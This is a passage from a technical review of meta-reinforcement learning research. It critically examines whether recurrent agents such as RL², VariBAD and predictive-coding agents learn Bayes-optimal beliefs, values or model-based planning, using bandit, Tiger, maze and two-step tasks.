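Networks often give wrong outputs when they run from states translated from the ideal machine. The coin predictor's error is then 0.030 nats per step, about a hundred times its normal error but still well below an untrained network's 0.152. The bandit agents do worse. In the uniform 0-or-1 bandit, the trained network loses 0.104 per pull from translated states, about as much as an untrained network loses in normal play. In the wide Gaussian bandit it loses 0.430, compared with 0.415 for the untrained network. The loss is small (0.008) only in the bandit with unequal priors, but the untrained network scores 0.005 there on the same measure, so the small loss is not evidence of learning.

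Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the ideal agents simulate the networks well "but not necessarily vice versa". This is accurate for the predictors but overstates the match for three of the four bandits, since training did almost nothing to improve the match in this direction.

### Why the networks' states may not be minimal

Mikulik and colleagues believe, but have not shown, that the networks behave partly like the listing machine above. A network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, even though both call for the same predictions. If so, one ideal state would have to map to two network states, which no map can do, however flexible. Neither log-loss nor reward penalises such duplicate states.

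The low D_s values weaken the explanation. If the network kept the two histories well apart within the leading components, the map from ideal to network could not fit both and D_s would be high. D_s is only 0.005 to 0.021 for the coin, the three-outcome task and the uniform bandit, so any large difference between the two histories must lie in the components that the projection discarded.

Discarding components could produce the same pattern even if the network's representation were minimal. For example, a network could store a single number as a position along a half-circle. This representation is minimal, with one state for each value, but it occupies two dimensions. If an experimenter keeps the first component and fixes the second at its average, the translated states fall off the curve, where the decoder was never trained. LSTM states are likely to curve in this way because half of each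 state is a squashed and gated copy of the other half. The failure to map ideal states to network states could therefore come from non-minimal states, from discarding components, or from both. Mapping the counts to all 64 or 512 dimensions would help separate these causes, because a curved but minimal representation would give a low error there and a list of histories would not.

Non-minimal states matter most when conditions change. A referee in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) suspected that the mismatch might reflect spurious correlations in the training data, and guessed that it could change behaviour on tasks unlike those in training. The test on 30-step episodes addresses only a small part of that concern.

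### The reservoir effect

An untrained bandit agent already scores well on D_s. In the uniform 0-or-1 bandit, 100 million steps of training reduced the network-to-ideal error from 0.036 to 0.023. In the bandit with unequal priors, training increased it slightly, from 0.028 to 0.040. Mikulik and colleagues attribute the untrained agent's good scores to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send each input history to its own point in state space, so its state is a redundant but complete record of the history, and a trained map can read the counts from it.

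A low D_s in this direction therefore shows only that the counts can be recovered from the network's state, which can be true of a network that has learned nothing. D_o adds little, because if the counts are recoverable and the network plays about as well as the ideal agent, the ideal agent will earn about the same reward when it plays from the recovered counts. A network with random recurrent weights and a well-trained output layer could pass both tests. One NeurIPS referee similarly objected that a mapping network with three hidden layers is expressive enough to make it hard to tell whether the structure found by the test belongs to the agent or to the mapping network.

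The evidence is stronger for the coin predictors. Their D_s from network to ideal fell from 0.343 to 0.031, so training reorganised their states around the counts. For the bandit agents, the harder test is from ideal to network, because the network's own decoder has to work on states built from the counts, and they failed it.

### Same counts, different outputs

A coin predictor and an agent playing a bandit with 0-or-1 rewards can use the same kind of memory, a pair of counts for each coin or arm. The reward objective changes the function from counts to output. The predictor turns one pair of counts into a probability, while an agent with two arms has to choose between them using all four counts.

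Simulation reveals almost nothing about how the network chooses an arm, because it compares outputs without examining the decoder. The decoder might compute a value for each arm and pick the larger one, or it might have learned a boundary in the space of counts without separate values, and both would get the same scores. IMPALA does train a value estimate, but nothing in the experiment shows that the choice of arm depends on it.

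The ideal agent keeps all four counts to the end of the episode, which is more than it needs in order to act, as we saw with the one-bit bandit player. The low D_s from network to ideal is evidence that these networks discarded little of this information, though they may have kept it because of the reservoir effect rather than because it was useful.

Later work on prediction has examined the stages of the computation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which itself compares trained transformers with exactly computed belief states, describes a finding from other work that transformers trained on constrained random walks compute a sufficient statistic in one stage and the predictive distribution in another, and that variants of the task share the first stage. There still seems to be no comparable account of how a meta-trained bandit agent gets from counts to a choice.

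One referee observed that the step from sufficient statistics to a decision need not be simple. In chess and Go, the board position is a sufficient statistic, yet strong programs look ahead from it. The referee added that the LSTM agents, as formulated, could not look ahead. There is little benefit to looking ahead in the two-armed bandit, which has a smooth value function. In the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the area chair doubted that tasks with analytic solutions resemble significant problems.

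### Horizon and discount

The bandit agents maximised reward over 20 pulls, discounted by 0.95 per pull. The optimal policy for this game comes from the Bellman equation over beliefs, with a value of zero after the last pull. Mikulik and colleagues give this equation but call the naive calculation intractable, so they replace its values with Gittins indices, which are exact for an endless game. This changes the problem, because more than a third of the total weight in an endless game discounted at 0.95 falls after pull 20.

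The error is clearest at the end of an episode. With a discount of 0.95, the Gittins index of an untried arm with a uniform prior is about 0.76 whether one pull remains or twenty, but the correct value for the last pull is 0.50. The reference agent therefore explores too readily in the later pulls.

The exact answer could have been computed for the 0-or-1 bandits. Their roughly one trillion possible histories reduce to 10,626 combinations of counts, and a program can work backwards through these in moments. The Gaussian bandits would take more effort.

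The consequences are probably small, but they make the comparison less precise. The reported gap is an absolute difference, so it would be positive whether a network earned more or less than the reference. It also uses undiscounted rewards, while training discounted them. A final gap of 0.005 per pull suggests that the agents play well, but it doesn't establish that they are Bayes-optimal. In the two-pull game worked through earlier, a greedy player and a Bayes-optimal one differ by only 0.004 per pull, so agents can earn nearly the same reward while exploring differently. The state comparison is unaffected, because the counts are the right belief for any horizon.

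Exploration is a poor sign that an agent has learned to value information. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes transformer agents meta-trained on a three-armed bandit. The discount factor on rewards from later episodes was set to zero, so the training objective gave an action no credit for helping in future episodes. The agents' behaviour still looked like sensible exploration. They chose almost at random early on, became more consistent as they gathered experience, and lost no appreciable performance.

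### Later tests

The simulation test has had one close follow-up on bandits, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025). Kuo and colleagues applied the test to RL² agents and to agents with an added prediction objective, and the agents trained only on reward again matched the ideal beliefs less well. They also studied bandits whose payouts drift and tasks in which an agent must give up reward to get information.

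More recent work has shifted from what recurrent agents store to how they use it over time. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) treats it as established that recurrent policies can summarize their history in meta-RL and other tasks with hidden information, and tries to explain how they combine single decisions into long-horizon strategies. A two-armed bandit task with twenty pulls offers little opportunity for such strategies.

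## Belief and policy as separate parts of a meta-RL agent

An RL² agent learns from reward both what to remember and how to act. Mikulik and colleagues could decode the ideal counts from such agents' memories, but the agents mostly played badly when run from memory states rebuilt from those counts. Other researchers have built agents with two separate modules, one that learns by prediction to estimate the belief state and another that learns from reward to turn that belief into actions. Comparing these agents with RL² helps separate the contributions of the two objectives.

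### Learning the belief from the task itself

Experimenters choose the tasks in a meta-RL problem, so the training program has access to the hidden task in every episode even though the agent does not. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, use that information as a training label. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such methods as trying to turn a meta-learning problem into an easier one, where the agent is told which of many tasks it faces.

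The belief module is a recurrent network that reads the history h and outputs a distribution b(θ | h) over tasks. Training minimises −log b(θ | h) for the task θ that generated the episode. As with the coins, the log-loss is lowest when b equals the posterior:

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) Πₜ P(rₜ, xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, θ)

Here x is the visible state. The policy never sees θ, so its action probabilities are the same for every task and cancel out of the product. The belief module can therefore learn from episodes that older versions of the policy played.

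The policy receives the visible state and the activations of the belief module's second-to-last layer, which carry more detail than its output. Gradients from the reward objective stop at those activations, so the module is trained only to represent the belief and the designers don't have to balance two losses. The split is not always complete, because in most of the experiments the actor (which chooses actions) and the critic (which estimates value) also have their own recurrent memories, which can store information that the belief module drops.

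Besides the full task description, Humplik and colleagues tried three other labels: the task's index in the training set, a learned embedding of the task, and the action that an expert trained on that one task would take. Sampling from the predicted expert action would be Thompson sampling, as in Ortega and colleagues' imitation agent, but here the prediction is only an input to a policy that learns from reward how to use it.

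On a bandit with 20 arms and 100 pulls, agents whose belief module predicted the best arm did worse than agents whose module predicted every arm's payout probability, but both did better than a baseline that was essentially RL². In four simulated movement tasks with sparse rewards, the agent with the full task description beat every agent that had no label. The one exception to this advantage was a simple search task, where the baseline did about as well because an agent that could learn only from its most recent episodes had too little data to train its belief module.

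The hardest task required a rolling robot to visit tiles on a 3×3 grid in an unknown order and to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. The agents trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences. The belief agent again did best when its label was the task description. It also beat an agent without a separate belief module, in which the log-loss shaped the actor's and critic's own memories. Humplik and colleagues could also read the belief directly. After the robot had found the first two tiles, the module assigned its probability for the third to their neighbours, as the rules for legal sequences require.

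Even with an accurate belief, the agent's exploration depended on the form in which the policy received it. Humplik and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that in early experiments a policy given a random sample from the learned posterior did worse than one given the belief itself. A sample does not show how uncertain the agent is. They also compared their agent with PEARL, a method whose policy acts on one sampled guess about the task at a time. When a robot had to find a target somewhere on a semicircle, the belief agent swept along the arc and skipped the parts it had already searched, while PEARL went to a single guessed point in each episode and returned to the start.

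### VariBAD: a belief without labels

Outside a designed training set there may be no task description to learn from. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, train the belief on what the agent observes. Their agent represents the unknown task by a short vector m and has three parts:

- An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the history up to time t and outputs q(m | hₜ), a Gaussian distribution described by its means and variances.
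- A decoder receives m, a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- A policy receives the visible state and the parameters of q, and chooses the action.

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, a model that squeezes data through a random, low-dimensional code and reconstructs it on the other side. At each time t, training raises the quantity

ELBOₜ = E_q[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁))

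where τ is the whole episode of states and rewards, given the actions. The name stands for evidence lower bound: the quantity never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the episode, which is itself too expensive to compute. The first term is the log-loss with its sign reversed, summed over every transition and reward in the episode. The encoder sees only the past, but the decoder must also account for what comes later, so m has to carry inferences about places the agent has not visited. The second term charges the encoder for moving its belief away from the previous one. At the start, the belief is a standard Gaussian.

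The full objective is J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ, where J is the expected return and λ weights the ELBO terms against it. The return depends on the encoder because the policy acts on the encoder's output, but Zintgraf and colleagues found that they could usually block the reward gradient from reaching the encoder. In their experiments, reward trains the policy and the ELBO trains the encoder and decoder, with separate optimisers. The policy trains only on the newest episodes, while the autoencoder uses a larger buffer of old ones. Removing the decoder and the ELBO, and letting the reward gradient reach the encoder, turns the agent into RL².

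The variances of q need not represent the agent's uncertainty. A decoder can learn that one value of m means "the goal is in one of these nine cells" and give each cell a probability of 1/9. The belief therefore depends on the encoder's whole output and how the decoder interprets it. In a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, the variances did reflect the agent's uncertainty. The decoder gave no chance of reward to cells the agent had already visited, and the variances fell close to zero once the agent found the goal.

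From its second episode on, a Bayes-optimal agent in that grid does as well as a player who knows where the goal is. VariBAD reached that level in its third episode, and posterior sampling, the multi-step form of Thompson sampling, needed about six. On four simulated robot tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode. RL² got less reward than VariBAD on one of the tasks and learned more slowly and less stably. Separating belief from policy helped, but training on reward alone achieved most of the same performance on these tasks.

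### Where look-ahead can sit

When VariBAD acts, it runs the encoder and the policy forward once per step and does not use the decoder. Zintgraf and colleagues describe this as an advantage, since planning over beliefs is intractable in most problems. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that VariBAD's policy, unlike RL²'s, is an ordinary feedforward network with no memory of its own.

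The agent explores well, so some part of it must reflect the Bellman equation over beliefs. Because the reward gradient is blocked, the encoder is not trained to compute values or plans. Training through the decoder does not teach it to do so either, since the decoder receives the actions as inputs and the encoder never has to predict what the policy will do. The value of information must therefore be encoded in the policy's weights, as a learned map from belief to action. Where RL² encodes it remains an open question, because a single set of weights both infers beliefs and chooses actions, and RL² may not divide the work in the same way.

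The policy also needs the number of steps left, which a posterior over tasks does not contain. It has to get this number from the visible state, its own memory or an extra input.

An agent of this kind could also plan while acting, because it already has a model of the environment. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest planning with the decoder as future work. If the planner simulated outcomes from a fixed belief, it would choose well among known options but assign no value to gathering information. To value information, it would have to feed each imagined outcome back through the encoder and continue from the resulting belief. The encoder and decoder can do this together because they supply the state update and the predictive distribution in the Bellman equation.

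Humplik and colleagues' agents could do more computation at run time, because their actors can have LSTMs. A recurrent actor could in principle refine a decision over several steps. Humplik and colleagues measured return and belief accuracy, but did not test whether their actors did so.

### RL² with and without decoders

The evidence so far concerns performance. Kuo and colleagues studied how separating belief from policy changes the agent's internal states, applying Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test to a wider set of tasks. Their predictive agent resembles VariBAD, but it predicts only the next observation and reward, and it allows the environment's hidden state to change during an episode. A recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 numbers, which holds the belief. A policy network with one hidden layer of 32 units takes the belief as input. The RL² baseline has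 the same layers, including the bottleneck, but no decoders, and it is trained entirely on reward. The predictive agent takes 30–40% longer to train.

A program can compute the Bayes-optimal solution to every task. The bandits include a two-armed bandit played for 40 pulls and three versions in which each arm switches between a good and a bad state. In the cart task, the agent moves along a track towards a goal at +1 or −1 and must infer the goal's position from noisy rewards. The other two tasks require more deliberate information-gathering.

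In the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the version. If a door is safe with probability p, opening it gives an average reward of 110p − 100, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.909. Reaching that threshold takes two agreeing reports at 80% accuracy and three at 70%. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step, so old reports become less reliable. At 70% accuracy, five agreeing reports in a row then raise p to only 0.916, and further agreeing reports cannot raise it above about 0.924.

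The oracle bandit has eleven arms and six pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 means arm 3 is the winner. Pulling the oracle first and then the winner five times earns 25.55 on average. Without the oracle, the best strategy is to try new arms until one pays 5 and then keep pulling it, which earns 14.4 on average.

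Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on the bandits, the cart task and the easier Tiger tasks. Only the predictive agent did so on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy and on the oracle bandit. On the oracle bandit, RL² learned to pull the oracle arm first, so it had learned that the information was worth a pull, but it did not use the answer consistently. It lacked a reliable memory of which number went with which arm. The predictive agent's decoders train that link directly, because predicting whether an arm will give a reward of 5 or 1 requires it.

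The next table gives the error (D_s) of a trained map that reconstructs the agent's bottleneck state from the ideal belief. A high error means the bottleneck contains information the belief does not determine. The last two columns show variants of the predictive agent.

| Task | RL² | Predictive agent | Without KL penalty | With policy gradient in encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
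| Switching bandit, symmetric arms | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.074 | 0.046 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.032 | 0.209 |

The predictive agent's states are more compact than those of RL² on every task, but RL²'s states also contain the belief, along with other information about the history. On the 80% Tiger task, a map recovers the ideal belief from RL²'s bottleneck with an error of 0.0008, against 0.0031 for the predictive agent. On the switching bandits, the extra information did RL² little harm, since both agents played about equally well from states built out of ideal beliefs. The errors in recovering the belief depend on the scale of the activations unless the experimenter normalises them, as Mikulik and colleagues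 did, so modest differences between agents deserve some caution.

The agent keeps its memory in the recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The compact state in the bottleneck is an output of that layer. In the two-armed bandit, the recurrent layer's error in the same direction was 0.214 for the predictive agent and 0.114 for RL², so by this measure the predictive agent's memory was more redundant. On the switching bandits, the predictive agent's recurrent layer had the lower error, but that error was still well above the bottleneck's. The predictive agent learned a compact summary of a memory that remained redundant, as log-loss allows.

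### Does the summary transfer?

Kuo and colleagues argue that the better states help with new tasks. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task at 70% accuracy and tested them, without further training, at 80%. The predictive agent scored −15.94, close to optimal, and RL² scored −25.56.

Two things weaken the inference. RL² had already fallen short of the optimum in the setting where it trained, so its lower score may reflect that shortfall rather than a failure to generalise. The predictive agent's score may also not show that it tracked the tiger well. Episodes lasted 30 to 40 steps, and an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score −15.7 over 30 steps with the training discount of 0.95. If the test scores use that discount, the predictive agent did about as well as this. It may have tracked the tiger well, or it may have been cautious enough to avoid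 the −100 penalties that RL² incurred.

In a second test, both agents trained on oracle bandits whose winning arm was always among arms 1 to 5, then continued training with the winning arm among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new arms much faster. RL² again started at a disadvantage because it never solved the oracle bandit.

### Prediction, compression and reward

Kuo and colleagues credit most of the improvement to predictive learning, but their agent differs from RL² in two other ways. A KL penalty applies whenever its belief changes, and its encoder receives no gradient from reward. They tested each difference with an ablation, a version of the agent with one element changed.

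Training the encoder on the policy gradient as well as on prediction did not improve its states overall. The errors fell slightly on the two-armed bandit but rose on the oracle bandit and the cart task. This agrees with Humplik and colleagues' finding that an agent with a separate belief module beat one with a shared memory.

Removing the KL penalty had larger effects. The bottleneck became easier to build from the ideal belief on the cart task and the symmetric switching bandit, but on most tasks the match got worse on at least some measures, and on the hardest ones it broke down. For the oracle bandit, the table's low error of 0.026 without the penalty is misleading, because a bottleneck that holds very little information is also easy to build from the ideal belief. The error in recovering the ideal belief from the bottleneck rose from 0.0008 to 0.244, which is worse than the 0.065 of RL².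 Some runs also failed on the hardest Tiger task. Prediction without the penalty therefore did not reproduce the predictive agent's success on the two tasks that most clearly set it apart from RL².

Kuo and colleagues did not test an RL² agent with a compression penalty and no decoders, which would settle the matter. Humplik and colleagues' results help a little. They applied a related penalty, an information bottleneck, to nearly all their agents, including the RL²-like baseline, and the belief agents still earned higher returns. Compression alone therefore didn't close the gap in return, but the belief agents had task labels, and nobody compared the agents' states with ideal beliefs.

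Kuo and colleagues compare two losses for training an agent's memory, not a prediction-trained network with a reward-trained agent. Both of their agents have policies trained on reward, and the predictive agent's encoder learns from histories that such a policy produced. If the policy stops pulling an arm, the encoder stops receiving data about it. The decoders' targets also include reward, so the encoder learns about the part of the world that matters for return.

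### What reward alone does to a memory

RL² stores the belief together with much other information, and its reward objective has no term for beliefs. Two further studies track the belief during training on reward.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks of 50 units to estimate value in tasks modelled on experiments with mice. An odour signals that a liquid reward will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version of the task, no reward comes on 10% of trials, so after an odour the network cannot be sure whether a reward is coming. The networks choose no actions, which isolates the value-learning half of actor-critic training.

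The ideal belief assigns a probability to each of 25 hidden states, one for each moment of waiting, and value is a weighted sum of those probabilities. The network was trained only on errors in value, but its activations still became more belief-like. In the version of the task with missing rewards, a linear map from the activations to the ideal belief explained 67% of the belief's variance after training, compared with 41% before. In the version without missing rewards, the figures were 61% and 38%.

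Networks with two units estimated value accurately, but the belief was much harder to recover from them than from larger networks. The larger networks kept more of the belief than they needed to estimate value. That extra information could be useful later, because a belief, unlike a value estimate for a single goal, is enough for any goal in the same environment.

The high score of untrained networks is another case of the reservoir effect. Hennig and colleagues confirmed this by freezing a network's random recurrent weights and training only the output layer. With a suitable starting scale for the weights, the network estimated value nearly as well as a fully trained one, and the belief could be reconstructed well from its activations. But its activations changed differently over time. The ideal belief returns to its resting state about 15 steps after an odour with no reward and about 10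 steps after a reward. Every fully trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, whereas the best frozen networks took around 200 steps after either. Decoding would have missed this difference, which shows that training changed how the network updates its state as well as what an observer can read from it.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks by Q-learning, in which the network estimates the value of each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They then estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is the number of bits one reveals about the other. In a T-shaped maze, the first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the end of a long corridor. With a corridor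 of 50 steps, the ideal belief carries up to 6.67 bits, and the best agents reached about 6.5. Across all agents and stages of training, return and mutual information correlated at 0.82. No agent with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

Choosing actions in this maze takes far less than 6.5 bits, since the agent only has to remember which way to turn and notice when it has reached the crossroads. However, the value of moving forward rises with each step towards the treasure because of the discount, so estimating it accurately requires knowing the position. The same difference between choosing actions and estimating their values appeared earlier in the three-pull bandit, and a network trained by Q-learning has to estimate the values.

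Lambrechts and colleagues also tested whether reward training discards the parts of a belief that do not matter for control. They added variables to the maze that drift at random, produce noisy observations and have no effect on reward. An ideal predictor would track them. During training, the hidden state came to hold less information about the drifting variables and more about the maze. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. The same happened in a task where the agent climbs a mountain using noisy altitude readings.

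Information about the irrelevant variables declined during training but did not disappear. With four drifting variables, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the maze at the end of training, partly because there was much more to know about them. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks "only focus on the relevant part" of the belief, a stronger claim than this result supports. Their data fit a weaker account, in which an untrained network holds traces of everything it observes and training gradually overwrites the unhelpful ones.

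They tested only networks that learn action values. They expect similar results from actor-critic methods, because a policy's value function approaches the optimal value function as the policy improves. That argument applies to the critic, but an actor with its own memory needs only enough of the belief to choose the next action, so it could discard much more of the belief than the critic.

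## Values and model-based choice inside meta-RL agents

An actor-critic agent learns to estimate future reward, so its activations should hold values as well as beliefs. It is harder to establish whether the agent also works out where each action would lead before it chooses. The best-known evidence comes from neuroscience. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) propose that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, which then learns new tasks through its activity alone, as an RL² agent does. They tested the idea on a recurrent network.

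In most of their experiments the network is a 48-unit LSTM of the RL² kind, which outputs action probabilities and a value estimate V. An actor-critic algorithm adjusts the weights using the reward prediction error, which compares the reward the agent gets with the reward it expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The training algorithm is model-free. It strengthens actions that came before reward and never predicts which state an action will lead to. It adds up the rewards of many steps before it relies on a value estimate. The researchers froze the weights before testing. The theory proposes that in the brain, dopamine carries the reward prediction error, δ.

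### What the units encode

In one experiment, the agent chooses between two targets, and a target's chance of giving a reward rises while the agent ignores it. A target that gives a reward with probability 0.1 when chosen every time gives one with probability 0.47 after being ignored for five trials. Wang and colleagues correlated each unit's activity with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the value of the left target, controlling for the other factors each time. Units encoded all four, as neurons do in monkeys that perform the same task. Almost all units also encoded the upcoming action, usually more strongly.

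These correlations do not show how the network chooses. The values of the two targets were almost perfectly anticorrelated (−0.95), so the analysis covered only the left one. A unit that appears to encode the left target's value might instead encode the difference between the two values, or a preference for the left target. It therefore remains unclear whether the network computes a value for each option, which the simulation tests also left unresolved for bandit agents.

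In another experiment, the payouts of two arms stayed fixed for one block of 100 trials and swapped every 25 trials in another block of 100. Like people who had done a similar task, the network adjusted faster when the payouts were unstable. Its effective learning rate, which the researchers inferred from its choices, was orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights. About 37% of its units tracked whether the payouts were stable.

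In the standard network, the training algorithm computes the prediction error δ from V, so δ is not an activation. A variant that received δ as input in place of the reward performed comparably. The researchers gave this variant a choice between a safe arm that always paid 1 and a risky arm that paid 4 with probability 0.125 or 0.5. With the weights frozen, subtracting 4 from δ whenever the risky arm paid made the agent choose that arm less, and adding 1 when it failed to pay made the agent choose it more. The fast learning in the activations can therefore use prediction errors. But some effect was to be expected, because the part of the network that chose actions received no other information about reward.

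Values in these networks also reflect what the agent has inferred. In a task with two cues, only one cue is rewarded at a time, and the rewarded cue switches without warning. After one trial revealed a switch, the agent's prediction error on seeing the other cue changed too, before the agent had experienced that cue's new outcome. At the start of each trial, the network's activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which cue was rewarded, and it jumped to the other cluster after a switch. A single belief about which cue was rewarded determined the value of both, so the agent did not need to look ahead.

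### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free choice from model-based choice, in which the agent uses knowledge of where its actions lead. In the version Wang and colleagues used, each trial begins with a choice between actions A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to state S2 with probability 0.2, and A2 does the reverse. One of the two states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. These reward probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping at the start of each trial.

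Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose the agent chooses A1, reaches S2 through a rare transition and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A1 again, because A1 came before the reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of S2's value and switches to A2, which usually leads there.

Researchers measure this with the stay probability, the fraction of trials on which the agent repeats its first choice from the previous trial. Reward raises the model-free learner's stay probability after both common and rare transitions. In the model-based learner, reward raises it after a common transition but lowers it after a rare one.

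Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each and tested them with frozen weights. The networks showed the model-based pattern. For one network, they compared its prediction errors with those of a model-based planner and a model-free algorithm that received the same sequence of trials. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and the model-free errors explained practically no additional variance. Wang and colleagues concluded that model-free training may be the source of the prefrontal cortex's model-based behaviour.

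### How a habit can look like planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that agents that never look ahead can produce the same behaviour. They first found that planning gains nothing in the original task, which has 70% common transitions, a second choice in each state and slowly drifting payouts. Their model-based agent was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and their model-free agent on 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations with the same result. Akam and colleagues then simplified the task to a form very close to the one Wang and colleagues later used, with 80% common transitions and payouts of 0.8 and 0.2 that swap between blocks. The model-based agent was then rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

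The simplification made the plain model-free agent appear model-based in the statistical analysis. When the agent makes the better first choice, 80% of its trials end in either a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, compared with 20% after the worse choice. A model-based agent tends to stay after these two kinds of trial. A model-free agent does too, because these trials mostly occur when it has already learned to prefer the better action. This apparent model-based behavior disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term to the regression for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

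Two other agents passed even the corrected test. Both learn a fixed habit, but they attach it to a richer description of the situation:

- The reward-as-cue agent remembers which state it reached on the last trial and whether it was rewarded there. It learns separate action values for each of the four combinations.
- The latent-state agent uses Bayes' rule to track the probability that each state is currently the better one. It then applies a fixed rule: choose A1 if S1 is better and A2 if S2 is better.

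| Agent | Model-based pattern in stay probabilities | Pattern after the correction | Influence of earlier trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model-free | Yes | No | Fades gradually |
| Model-based | Yes | Yes | Fades gradually |
| Reward-as-cue | Yes | Yes | Last trial only |
| Latent-state | Yes | Yes | Fades gradually |

Wang and colleagues also measured the influence of earlier trials, and they argue that its gradual fading rules out a model-free alternative. The fading rules out the reward-as-cue agent but not the latent-state agent, which Akam and colleagues could distinguish from their own model-based agent only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits.

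That method would not help with Wang and colleagues' comparison, because their reference planner also tracks the probability that S1 is the better state. Call this probability b. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8b in S1 and 0.9 − 0.8b in S2, so a planner that weighs the two states by the transition probabilities finds

Q(A1) − Q(A2) = 0.6 × [(0.1 + 0.8b) − (0.9 − 0.8b)] = 0.48 × (2b − 1)

This is positive exactly when b exceeds one half, so the planner and the habit both choose A1 whenever S1 is more likely to be the better state. The habit is Bayes-optimal because neither action is more informative than the other. A reward in S1 and no reward in S2 each multiply the odds in favour of S1 by nine.

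The prediction errors cannot distinguish the two either, because a critic that has learned the correct value for each b produces the same δ as the planner, even if the network never predicts the outcomes of its actions. Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that the network holds a belief about which state is better and values that follow from it, but not that it plans.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), by Alver and Precup, describes these agents as learning to act optimally in partially observable environments that consist of several related tasks. In the two-step task, the hidden part of the environment is a single bit, which the network's memory has to estimate. Once it has a good estimate, the agent can choose its action by comparing that estimate with a threshold.

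### What evidence from inside would decide

A planning network would have to represent the likely next state for each available action, including the one it rejects, and combine each prediction with the value of that state. An experimenter could look for these predictions before the choice. A network with the latent-state habit would not have them. If changing the predicted result of A1 from S1 to S2 reversed the choice while the belief about which state is better stayed fixed, the network would be using a model of its actions.

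Wang and colleagues' network is poorly suited to this test because the transition probabilities in its task never changed during training. The weights could therefore encode them, and the activations did not have to represent them. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which common transitions occasionally become rare and vice versa. A fixed habit fails after such a switch, and recordings can distinguish state predictions from reward predictions.

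Even these reversals may not be enough to show that a meta-trained network makes model-based choices. The task has only two possible transition patterns, and either of two states can be the better one, so the network could learn the right action for all four combinations over thousands of episodes. A stronger test would leave some combinations out of training and check whether the network handles them.

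The amount of information a policy can use also affects whether its behavior looks model-free or model-based. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a network with two pathways, one that learns a simple default policy under a complexity penalty and another that departs from the default when the goal requires it. On the two-step task, the default policy showed the model-free pattern, while the other policy showed the model-based pattern. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also compares habitual and goal-directed learning on this task, using explicitly cued reversals of the transitions.

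### An agent that can imagine before it moves

All the agents described so far in this section must act immediately. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a meta-RL agent the option of spending time on an imagined sequence of moves, which they call a rollout.

The agent moves through a 4×4 maze whose edges wrap around. Each 20-second episode has new walls and a new hidden goal. When the agent reaches the goal, it gets a reward and jumps to a random square, and it can then return to the goal for more reward. A move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout saves time overall if it saves more than about a third of a move.

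A recurrent network with 100 gated units sees its position, the walls, the time, and its last action and reward. It chooses among four moves and a rollout. A rollout proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes the square it considers most likely to hold the goal as its imagined goal.
2. The policy selects an imagined move, the agent's world model predicts the resulting position, and the network updates a copy of its hidden state as if it had moved there.
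3. This repeats until the agent reaches the imagined goal or has made eight imagined moves.
4. The agent returns to its real position and its original hidden state. Its next input includes the list of imagined moves and one bit that records whether they reached the goal.
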